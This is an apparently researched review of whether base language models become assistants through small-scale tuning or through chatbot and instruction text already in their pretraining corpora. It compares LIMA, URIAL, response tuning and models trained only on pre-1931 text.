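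For each of $n$ requests $x_i$, the tester writes an assistant-style reply $a_i$ and a reply $b_i$ that is equally correct but in another style. If the request is "Why does bread go stale?", $a_i$ might be "Bread goes stale mainly because its starch crystallises. To slow this down, you can freeze it." A forum-style $b_i$ might be "mostly the starch crystallising, stick it in the freezer". The average log-probability per token of a reply $y$ is

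$$\ell_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model's preference for the assistant style, $g$, and the change in that preference, $D$, are then

$$g_\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\ell_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)-\ell_\theta(b_i \mid x_i)\bigr], \qquad D = g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}.$$

"Before" is the stage-1 checkpoint and "after" is the base model that results from mid-training. A single value of $g$ means little, because one style may simply be more predictable than the other. Taking the difference between two checkpoints removes any such advantage that stays constant. The numbers in this table are invented:

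| Average log-probability per token | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant-style replies | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Forum-style replies | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Preference $g$ | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Here $D$ is 0.5, which adds up to a large change over a whole reply. If both replies are 40 tokens long, the forum-style one is about $e^{8}$, or 3,000, times as likely as the assistant-style one before mid-training. Afterwards, the assistant-style one is about $e^{12}$, or 160,000, times as likely as the forum-style one. These ratios don't predict how often the model will write like an assistant, because they compare two exact wordings and there are many other ways to write a forum reply.

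Mid-training on carefully edited web pages could also raise $D$ by making all tidy prose more likely. To check this, the tester can replace the forum replies with encyclopaedic ones that are just as well written. If $D$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, most of the original change came from a preference for tidy prose. The tester can also put the same replies under a headline instead of a request. If the change is similar, that would mean the model has learned the wording more than how to carry out requests.

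The best control is a second mid-training run without instruction data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) applies the same principle to individual texts. The researchers trained GPT-Neo-1.3B for 16 passes on 56 texts too recent to have been in its pretraining data. They scored these texts and 55 similar ones held out of training, before the first update and after every later one. The held-out texts show how much the scores change without direct exposure.

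Barbero and colleagues compared a model before and after training, although the training was reinforcement learning rather than mid-training. They measured how likely Qwen2.5 7B and Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from it, were to produce the questions used in that training. Many questions became more likely, with some rising in probability from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. The researchers caution that a model may learn a type of question while every exact wording stays improbable. A tester should therefore average over many replies and vary their wording.

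The comparison requires weights from before and after mid-training, which few developers release. The Allen Institute publishes them for OLMo. Arcee AI's TrueBase and finished Trinity-Large-Base, which come from the same run, are a rougher equivalent. The test would work poorly on ZAYA1-8B because its stage-1 checkpoint had already been trained on conversations, so $D$ could be close to zero even though the model had seen billions of tokens of instruction data.

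## Were the first small-data results obtained on clean base models?

Two projects from 2023 did the most to establish that a base model needs very little to become an assistant. LIMA used 1,000 examples, and URIAL used only a prompt. What these results show about pretraining depends on how much chatbot text was in the base models' training data. LIMA started from LLaMA, whose developers described its corpus in enough detail to show that it contained almost no chatbot text. Much less is known about the training data of the models used in URIAL and most later replications.

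### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples totaling about 750,000 tokens. Most of the text came from websites where people answer each other's questions or explain how to do things.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 |
| wikiHow | 200 |
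| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 |
| Zhou and colleagues themselves | 200 |

They took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, each with its top answer, and dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. They used wikiHow titles as requests and the articles as responses. They wrote the last 200 responses in the tone of an AI assistant, and many of these acknowledge the question before answering it. Thirteen of the requests they wrote were harmful to some degree, and they answered these with full or partial refusals.

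Crowd workers compared the tuned model's replies with those of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. These figures include ties, so people preferred LIMA to GPT-4 in fewer than 43% of cases. Still, LIMA usually did better than the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples.

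Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's replies themselves and rated 50% excellent and 12% failures. Most of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that did not, 45% of the replies were excellent and 20% were failures, so LIMA could also answer well in some formats unlike those in its training examples.

LIMA could hold a limited conversation even though none of its 1,000 training examples had a second turn. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty edited from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

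They took this jump as further evidence that a model learns to converse in pretraining and that a little tuning can bring this ability out. Whether the model learned it from ordinary text depends on what LLaMA's corpus contained.

### LLaMA's corpus

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists every source in the corpus, with its share of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the 65B model.

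| Source | Share | Latest text |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, five snapshots | 67% | 2020 |
| C4, another web corpus | 15% | 2020 or earlier |
| GitHub | 4.5% | no date |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | August 2022 |
| Books | 4.5% | no date |
| arXiv | 2.5% | no date |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | no date |

The web text, 82% of the total, ends about two years before ChatGPT and also predates InstructGPT. The Wikipedia text ends three months before ChatGPT. The books come from Project Gutenberg, which are in the public domain, and from Books3, part of a 2020 dataset. ChatGPT's output could therefore have entered the corpus only through GitHub, arXiv and Stack Exchange, which make up 9% of the tokens.

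ChatGPT output probably didn't enter LLaMA's pretraining data either. According to Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card*, the model was trained between December 2022 and February 2023, so its developers would have had to collect any such text in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that they used their processors for about five months in all, which suggests that the project was well under way before ChatGPT came out.

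Even a pessimistic assumption gives a small amount. Suppose that the Stack Exchange data ran to the end of December 2022 and that ChatGPT wrote a tenth of that month's text. Stack Overflow, the largest of the sites, opened in 2008, so one month is about 1/170 of the archive if posting was steady. Stack Exchange supplied 28 billion tokens, which gives

$$28 \times 10^9 \times \frac{1}{170} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 16 \text{ million}$$

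tokens of chatbot text. That is about 0.001% of the corpus, though still some twenty times the size of LIMA's tuning set. It would also consist of answers to forum questions, not conversations in which an assistant introduces itself and takes requests.

Instruction data from before ChatGPT is harder to rule out. Super-Natural Instructions, for example, dates from 2022, and researchers often put such collections on GitHub. Touvron and colleagues filtered their GitHub data by licence and file quality but mention no check for instruction datasets. A few may therefore have been included by accident, but nothing in their description suggests that they added any on purpose.

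The corpus did contain a lot of human question-and-answer text, some of it from the same sites as LIMA's examples. Touvron and colleagues took the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites and sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score, so LLaMA trained on questions followed immediately by their best-rated answers. Zhou and colleagues paired their questions and answers the same way. LLaMA's Stack Exchange data came to 28 billion tokens, about 37,000 times the size of LIMA's whole tuning set.

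Some of LIMA's 400 Stack Exchange examples were very likely in LLaMA's corpus. Others probably were not, because Zhou and colleagues drew on 174 sites and evened out the sampling between large and small ones. Touvron and colleagues don't list wikiHow or Reddit as separate sources, and they don't name the sites in their web crawl, which may well include pages from both.

LLaMA comes close to being a clean baseline, since training on human questions and answers doesn't disqualify a model. Touvron and colleagues report that the untuned 65B model was "already able to follow basic instructions", which is a useful indication of what a model can learn from human text.

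Most of the published sample outputs from this model begin with the opening of a document. One opens with the first line of a recommendation letter for a job feeding dragons, which the model completes fluently. Another sets a scene between the scientists Gauss and Curie, and the model writes a long conversation with labelled speakers. Evidently, a model doesn't need chatbot transcripts to learn turn-taking. The tuned model can also start from a plain command, such as one to write a conversation between the Sun and Pluto.

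### A prompt instead of tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, approached the superficial alignment hypothesis by comparing base and tuned models word by word. They gave a request $q$ to a tuned model and recorded its reply $o_1, o_2, \dots$, always taking the most likely token. At each position $t$, they then gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and found the rank of the tuned model's next token in the base model's predictions:

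$$\eta_t = 1 + \bigl|\{v : p_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > p_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}\bigr|.$$

A rank of 1 means the token is also the base model's most likely one. Lin and colleagues call a position "shifted" if the rank is greater than 3.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat's replies were also the base model's most probable token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The shifted tokens, those outside the top three, mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of a reply. In one reply about a dog breed, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size came at positions where the two models' top tokens matched. Two other pairs of models, one of them based on Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

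This comparison favored the base model, because at every step it continued a reply that the tuned model had begun. In a 200-token reply, the base model would rank a different token first in about 45 places, and at any of them it might have turned the text into a quiz or a forum thread if it had been generating on its own. The measurement supports the claim that the knowledge came from the base model. It doesn't show where the base model learned to continue a reply, since earlier training on chat data would also make the two models agree.

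Lin and colleagues then tried to get assistant behavior without any tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts the same prompt before every request. It contains a short description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example requests with carefully written responses. The example requests concern renewable energy, a detective who wants a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and someone who wants to torture a friend over stolen money. The responses engage with the question, use a numbered list where appropriate, and end with a friendly summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

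GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the replies to 1,000 test requests on a scale of 1 to 5, covering qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. The average scores were:

| Base model | Plain template, no examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their official tuned versions. The style of the examples in the prompt mattered a great deal, and Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with ordinary, plainly worded ones. Lin and colleagues modelled URIAL's example responses on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and adapted the description of the assistant from Llama 2's chat version. The prompt therefore supplied much of the assistant's manner, and the base model had to extend it to new subjects.

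Lin and colleagues write that their three base models "are not tuned with any instruction data", but this doesn't tell us what the models saw in pretraining. For Llama 2, the cutoff date helps answer that. Meta's model card, *Llama 2 7b*, gives a pretraining cutoff of September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. It also dates some tuning data as late as July 2023, but that data was for the chat version.

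Much less is known about the contents of Llama 2's corpus than about LLaMA's. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the data only as a new mix of publicly available material, 40% larger than before. According to the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, neither the paper nor the model card gives any detail on the datasets. Given the cut-off date, the corpus is very unlikely to contain ChatGPT transcripts, but it could still contain an older instruction collection that Meta added on purpose.

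With the plain template and no examples, both Llama 2 models scored about 1.5 out of 5 for safety, close to the minimum. A base model that had trained on many assistant refusals would probably have scored higher, so the results weakly suggest that these models had not. They could still have trained on instruction data without refusals, such as Flan-style tasks.

The date of Mistral 7B's pretraining data is uncertain, but the model came out in 2023, so the data could include chatbot text. URIAL beat the official tuned version by its widest margin on this model, and the possible chatbot text makes that result harder to interpret than those on Llama 2.

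### Nine base models compared

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, extended the URIAL comparison to nine base models. They used MT-Bench, in which each request has a follow-up and GPT-4 judges both replies. The last column of the next table shows the tuned model's lead, averaged over both replies.

| Base model | URIAL, first reply | Tuned, first reply | Tuned model's average lead |
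|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 1.70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 1.37 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 8.96 | 2.49 |

The gap varies with the base model, from almost nothing to about a quarter of the scale. URIAL beat the tuned version on the first reply only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had included in their original study.

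The gap between the tuned model and the base model with URIAL doesn't reliably measure how much instruction data the base model had seen, because it also depends on how good the developer's tuning was. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the first-reply score rose by only 0.1 with URIAL, while the tuned version gained 1.59. The wide gap for Llama 3 is therefore due more to Meta's improved post-training than to the base model.

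The URIAL scores are a little more informative, but they are inconclusive. Among the small Llama models, the first-reply score rose from 5.75 to 6.84 and then 6.95. More instruction data in the later corpora could explain this, but so could the larger size of those corpora. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, 40% more than its predecessor, and Llama 3 on over 15 trillion.

The scores for second replies fit the idea of heavy exposure to chat data less well. With URIAL, Llama 2 70B scored 6.61, Llama 3 70B only 5.09 and GPT-4-Base 5.04. Models trained on large numbers of multi-turn conversations should have done better on follow-up questions. The prompt partly explains the low scores, because all three of its examples end after one reply. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral 7B v0.2's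 rose by only 0.13.

The results without any examples were more suspicious. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, compared with 7.00 with URIAL, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25, compared with 6.95. Both models needed suitable sampling settings to score this well, above all a temperature of 0, which means always choosing the most likely token. With more random sampling, the base model's replies got much worse, while the tuned version's barely changed. A helpful reply was already the base model's most likely continuation, but much of the remaining probability was on worse replies.

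In the earlier study, Llama 2 depended far more on the examples. URIAL raised the helpfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 3.05 to 4.22, a gain of 29% of the scoring range. The gain for Llama 2 70B was 26%. In the later study, the gains were only 4% for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

One would expect this if the later models had already trained on instruction data. Better pretraining seems to explain it less fully, since the much stronger Llama 2 70B depended on the prompt almost as much as the 7B model. But the two studies used different requests and scoring instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Running Llama 2 without examples on MT-Bench, with the same settings, would be a fairer test.

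Zhao and colleagues also varied the three examples to test which parts mattered. The responses without their requests worked nearly as well as the complete examples, scoring 6.94 against 6.99 for Mistral 7B v0.2 and 6.83 against 6.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they paired each request with a response from an unrelated category, the scores fell to 4.13 and 3.73. So the examples mainly helped by showing what a good response looks like. The models already tended to follow a request with a response, which they could have learned from Stack Exchange, from instruction data or from both.

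Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with SFT, using the same examples from a high-quality synthetic set for both. On Mistral 7B v0.2, with up to 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well on first replies, and SFT was effective with as few as three. On Llama 3.1 8B, SFT needed at least 2,000 examples to match the best prompt, which had 20 or 30. Effective tuning with three examples is a more striking result than LIMA's with a thousand, but Mistral's training data is also much less certain than that of LIMA's base model.

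### How exposed was each base model?

| Result | Base model | Latest pretraining data | Documented instruction content | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | LLaMA 65B | Web to 2020, Wikipedia to August 2022, some sources undated | No deliberate additions; 2% Stack Exchange | Low |
| URIAL | Llama 2 7B and 70B | September 2022 | No details of the datasets | Low for chatbot text, unknown for added data |
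| URIAL | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Unknown | Only the statement that it is untuned | Unknown |
| URIAL, repeated | Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | "Publicly available online data" | Unknown |
| URIAL, repeated | Llama 3 70B | December 2023 | "Publicly available online data" | Unknown, with some chatbot text likely |
| URIAL, repeated | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.2, Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-4-Base | Unknown | No details with the results | Unknown |
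| Short programs (2026) | OLMo 3 7B and 32B | 2025, since it includes GPT-4.1's output | 1.45 million Tulu 3 examples, Flan, synthetic questions and answers | High, if the test used the released base models |

The data for Llama 3 8B ends at about the time Hugging Face's count of ChatGPT phrases in FineWeb began to rise, and the data for the 70B model ends nine months later.

The last row concerns the program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues. They cite LIMA and URIAL as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis and test it on SmolLM3 3B and two OLMo 3 models. A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance on some of their tasks, which include instruction following. They compare randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions, with no separate category for mid-training. If "pretrained" here means the released OLMo 3 base model, it had already been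 trained on the instruction data listed in the table.

Going by the table, LIMA, the earliest result, was nearly right to assume that its base model had had no training as an assistant. LLaMA had seen almost no chatbot text and, as far as its documentation shows, no deliberately added instruction data, yet 1,000 examples turned it into a fairly good assistant by the standards of early 2023. The tuned model's ability to answer requests came from human writing, including billions of tokens of forum answers, and from the tuning set. Its courteous, uniform tone came at least partly from the 200 responses that Zhou and colleagues wrote themselves.

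Repeating the result on Llama 3 or OLMo 3 may not be independent confirmation that ordinary text is enough, because these newer models may have started with much more of the assistant's behaviour. LIMO and s1, which extend the small-data claim to reasoning, also started from later models.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different models. URIAL on Llama 2 is closer to LIMA's position, since the dates rule out most chatbot text, while URIAL on Mistral 7B can't be matched to either reading. Even the conclusion about LLaMA relies on its developers' description of the corpus, because nobody has reported searching the corpus for stray instruction data. Models with older or searchable corpora allow a stricter test, and Hewitt and colleagues, among others, have worked with such models.

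## Can a model that never saw a chatbot be made into an assistant cheaply?

Researchers can avoid chatbot text in a base model's training data by using a model from before chatbots were common. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic turned language models into assistants mainly with a prompt, a year before ChatGPT came out. Their seven models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and each was trained on 400 billion tokens. The training data was 55% filtered Common Crawl text and 32% books. The rest included Python code, Stack Exchange, film scripts and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, so the data already contained examples of people talking to each other and solving each other's problems.

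The 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. It was several times as long as URIAL's prompt and took up most of the models' 8,192-token context window. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before they had any tests to optimise it for.

One of the tests consisted of about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse reply, on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters. For each request $q$, the researchers checked which reply $a$ had the higher value of

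$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}.$$

This measures how much the request raises the probability of the reply, so a reply doesn't score higher just for being short or common. The prompt raised the scores, and larger models did better with it than smaller ones. Harmlessness also improved, although the assistant never refuses anything in the 14 conversations.

In the other test, crowd workers talked to two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times. Ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Askell and colleagues suspect that the largest model was better but that the workers didn't notice, because they had too little training and an incentive to hurry. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse than the full prompt.

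Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of the worker comparison because they expected those models to drop out of the dialogue format and fail to stop after a reply. The ratings therefore don't show how much the prompt helped. Even with the prompt, the models made things up when people used them as general assistants. Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompted model would only imitate the manner of an honest expert, and might falsely imply that it could book a flight. The prompt made the smaller models worse at writing code and the two largest better.

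The researchers also found a way to do without the prompt once it had done its work, which they call context distillation. They trained the model to predict, without the prompt $C$, what the original model $p_0$ would have predicted with it:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\bigr).$$

The loss is zero when the distilled model's predictions match the prompted model's. Tuning on the text of the prompt has a different effect. A model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model tuned on that list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a text. Workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

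The corpus is not public, but it can't include ChatGPT's output because the paper predates ChatGPT. A prompt was therefore enough to turn a model that had almost certainly never seen an assistant into a recognisable one, though it was far less reliable than later assistants.

### Tuning on responses without requests

The models could still learn from the 14 conversations how a reply relates to a request. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced every request in the 1,030-example version of LIMA with an empty string and tuned two base models on the responses alone, a method they call response tuning. The data contains examples of good replies but no direct information about which reply belongs to which request.

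They also tuned the same base models on narrow tasks, such as writing a poem with a given title. A judge model then compared each narrowly tuned model's responses to the varied requests in AlpacaEval with those of the same base model tuned on complete LIMA examples. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Tuning data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
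| LIMA responses without requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning comes surprisingly close to ordinary tuning. Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the responses could have revealed the requests. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the request, but OLMo's win rate was still 43.3% after they roughly removed these restatements. The template also labels the speakers as user and assistant, which might be a hint, but Llama 2's win rate fell only to 41.8% with the labels "A" and "B".

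Response tuning can get a base model to answer requests without teaching it which reply fits, if the model already prefers the right one. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a probability of 1.9% to tiramisu recipes, 0.1% to good replies to other requests, and 98% to everything else, such as a list of further requests. If tuning makes good replies to any request a thousand times as likely relative to everything else, the three weights become 1,900, 100 and 98, and the model writes a tiramisu recipe about 91% of the time.

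To test whether base models have this preference, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of requests and measured how often

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the response to request $x$ and $y'$ is the response to another request. The inequality held for 80.4% of pairs with the Llama 2 base model and 77.4% after tuning on LIMA. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. So tuning did not improve the ability to match replies to requests, at least by this measure.

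The test is easy to pass, however. A tiramisu recipe becomes more likely after any text that mentions tiramisu, whether or not that text contains a request. A model could therefore pass mostly by keeping to the subject, which it can learn from any kind of document. The comparison also doesn't correct for length, so a short reply on the wrong subject can score higher than a long one on the right subject.

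### Narrow tasks and three rules

Tuning on narrow tasks gives the model neither varied requests nor suitable replies to them. Even so, a model tuned on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. A model tuned on mathematics problems followed the format of its training data on similar problems, but on other requests it often kept only the ending, four hash signs and a number.

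Models tuned on chess were the exception, answering almost every request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because nearly all chess games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of a response very predictable. The chess data also contained no requests in words, only the two players' ratings.

Tuning on the best narrow task reached only about half to two thirds of the win rate of response tuning. Broad examples evidently help, but the base model needs very little training to start answering.

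Hewitt and colleagues then tried to write the missing part by hand. Their adapter multiplies the base model's probability for each next token $w$ by a second probability that comes from fixed rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are three rules:

1. Make the end of the text more likely as the response gets longer.
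2. Raise or lower the probability of 15 fixed tokens by the same amount at every step. For example, this discourages "I" and "We", with which the base model often began a needless refusal.
3. Penalise tokens that the response has already used.

Under these rules, Llama 2 7B had a win rate of 24.4% with no further training. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the first rule, 16.3% without the second and 14.3% without the third. The researchers adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of requests, so the rules reflect some knowledge of good replies. But none of them depends on the user's request, so any connection between the request and the reply must come from the base model.

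The base model may have learned that connection from instruction data in its pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include such data, and that their results would be less surprising if this had happened here, so they used two models. They had no guarantee that Llama 2 was pretrained without instruction data. OLMo-7B-Feb2024 is weaker, but its developers had said publicly that they did not intentionally include any. The two models led to similar conclusions, which suggests that response tuning and narrow tuning can work without added instruction data. The evidence for the three rules comes only from Llama 2.

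OLMo-7B-Feb2024 may still not be a clean baseline. The developers' statement covers only what they added on purpose, and a model from February 2024 could have picked up pasted chatbot conversations from its web data. Llama 2's data predates ChatGPT but may include an older instruction collection. Since these weaknesses differ, earlier exposure to assistant behaviour could explain both results only if it came from a different source in each model, which would be an unlucky coincidence.

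### Models trained on old text

Some researchers now remove this doubt by training only on text from before computers. The largest such model in early 2026 was talkie, a "vintage" language model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

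Even this corpus contains some later text, because archives misdate documents and editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. As a result, talkie can name the US president in 1936 and has picked up some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks do little harm to the study of assistants, because a footnote on Roosevelt exposes a model to some history but not to chatbot conversations.

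Levine and colleagues made talkie conversational in three stages:

1. They extracted requests and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias, and tuned the base model on them in a simple chat format.
2. They had the model reply to synthetic requests, such as to summarise a document, and trained it to prefer the replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern chat model, had judged better.
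3. They tuned it again on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, to smooth out remaining faults.

In the second stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. That stage began after the tuning on old books, so the 2.0 is a rough measure of what the books had achieved. By a modern judge's standards, talkie was still poor at following instructions. The scores don't show how much of this weakness came from the small amount of suitable material in the books and how much from the base model.

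Levine and colleagues describe the chat version as made without modern chat transcripts or instruction data. That fits the first stage well, but the third stage used conversations involving a modern assistant. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's list of models, mentions the old books and the judge but not these conversations. The researchers do acknowledge that a modern judge shapes the model's behaviour. After the second stage, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters talked in lists, a habit it is unlikely to have learned from the old books.

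Trip Venturella ran into the same difficulty on a smaller project, Mr. Chatterbox, a 340-million-parameter model trained on 28,035 Victorian books (about 2.9 billion tokens). *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model you can run* (Willison, 2026) reports that Venturella first tried tuning it on plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they didn't contain enough exchanges. Dialogue from the books gave poor results, and synthetic conversations by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini worked. This could mean that a model without chatbot text needs modern examples, but Mr. Chatterbox is tiny and had little training, so it may just have needed easier ones. Plays also contain few examples of one character carrying out another's requests, as an assistant would.

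### One thousand examples from before 1913

TypewriterLM is a closer parallel to LIMA. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained this 7.24-billion-parameter model for about two and a half epochs on 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. The rest included parliamentary debates and court proceedings, which contain many questions and answers, though not quite like exchanges with an assistant.

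Luo and colleagues wanted to keep modern language out of the tuning as well, so they built each response from a passage in an old document. A response could use only words from its passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program discarded any response that broke this rule. They then used a language model to rank the remaining responses, kept the best 1,000, had Claude Opus write a request to fit each one, and checked the results by hand. They call the set History-LIMA.

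They also made a version with 30 multi-turn conversations. Half came from old dialogues, including catechisms and exchanges in Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with the original speeches as the assistant's replies.

To get more data, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM's base model on History-LIMA in reverse, so that it learned to write a request for a given response. The model then wrote requests for many other responses taken from old documents. A different language model filtered the pairs, leaving 287,860. They tuned one version of TypewriterLM on this set and another on the 1,000 examples.

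| Model | Pretraining text | Tuning data | Part played by modern models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 2.9 billion tokens, Victorian | Synthetic conversations | Wrote the conversations |
| talkie | 260 billion tokens, before 1931 | Pairs from old books, judged replies, synthetic conversations | Judged replies and took part in conversations |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | 1,000 pairs | Wrote the requests and ranked the responses |
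| TypewriterLM, large set | The same | 287,860 pairs | Filtered the pairs |

Luo and colleagues report that their tuned models are comparable with other models trained on old text, whose developers relied on modern language models for supervision. This suggests that a thousand examples are quite effective even when the base model has never seen a chatbot. However, those other models are weak by current standards. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, TypewriterLM's base version scores 36.1%, compared with 49.8% for talkie's and 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019.

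Modern models also had some influence on TypewriterLM. The vocabulary rule limits which words a response may contain, but not how they are arranged or which responses survive the ranking, and a modern judge will tend to keep the passages that most resemble a modern assistant's reply. Still, the ranking could only select passages, not add modern vocabulary, and a thousand examples leave much less room for outside influence than talkie's three stages. TypewriterLM is therefore better evidence on the superficial alignment hypothesis, while talkie mainly shows that a model trained on old text can become a fairly good conversation partner with enough help from its developers.

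Luo and colleagues found evidence that the cutoffs are real by measuring the probability each model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 historical events and their years. The models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff than to those of earlier events, while Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities changed little with the date of the event.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

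"Cheaply" has meant a prompt, a thousand examples and three hand-written rules so far, and these are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put them on one scale with their measure of program length. Formally, the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\},$$

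where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use those weights. No procedure can compute this minimum in general, so the researchers searched for short programs and took the shortest they found as an upper limit. The true minimum may be lower.

The researchers built three kinds of program, which contain either a prompt, a set of tuning examples, or a set of changes to the weights. Each also includes a short script to run the model, but standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length. For prompts and examples, they used the model itself to compress the text. The compressed length in bits is about equal to the model's total prediction loss on the text, using base-2 logarithms, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. Earlier training on instruction data could therefore shorten a program, because the model would need fewer examples and could compress each one further.

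This method has an advantage over the experiments on old text because it counts outside help. If a modern model writes the tuning examples, anything the tuned model learns from them has to fit into the bits of the program, and so adds to the total.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues ran most of their tests on stage-1 checkpoints. At that stage, OLMo 3 had not yet trained on its mid-training mix, which includes Tulu 3 examples, so instruction data had less chance to affect the results than with the released base model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to 72.2%.

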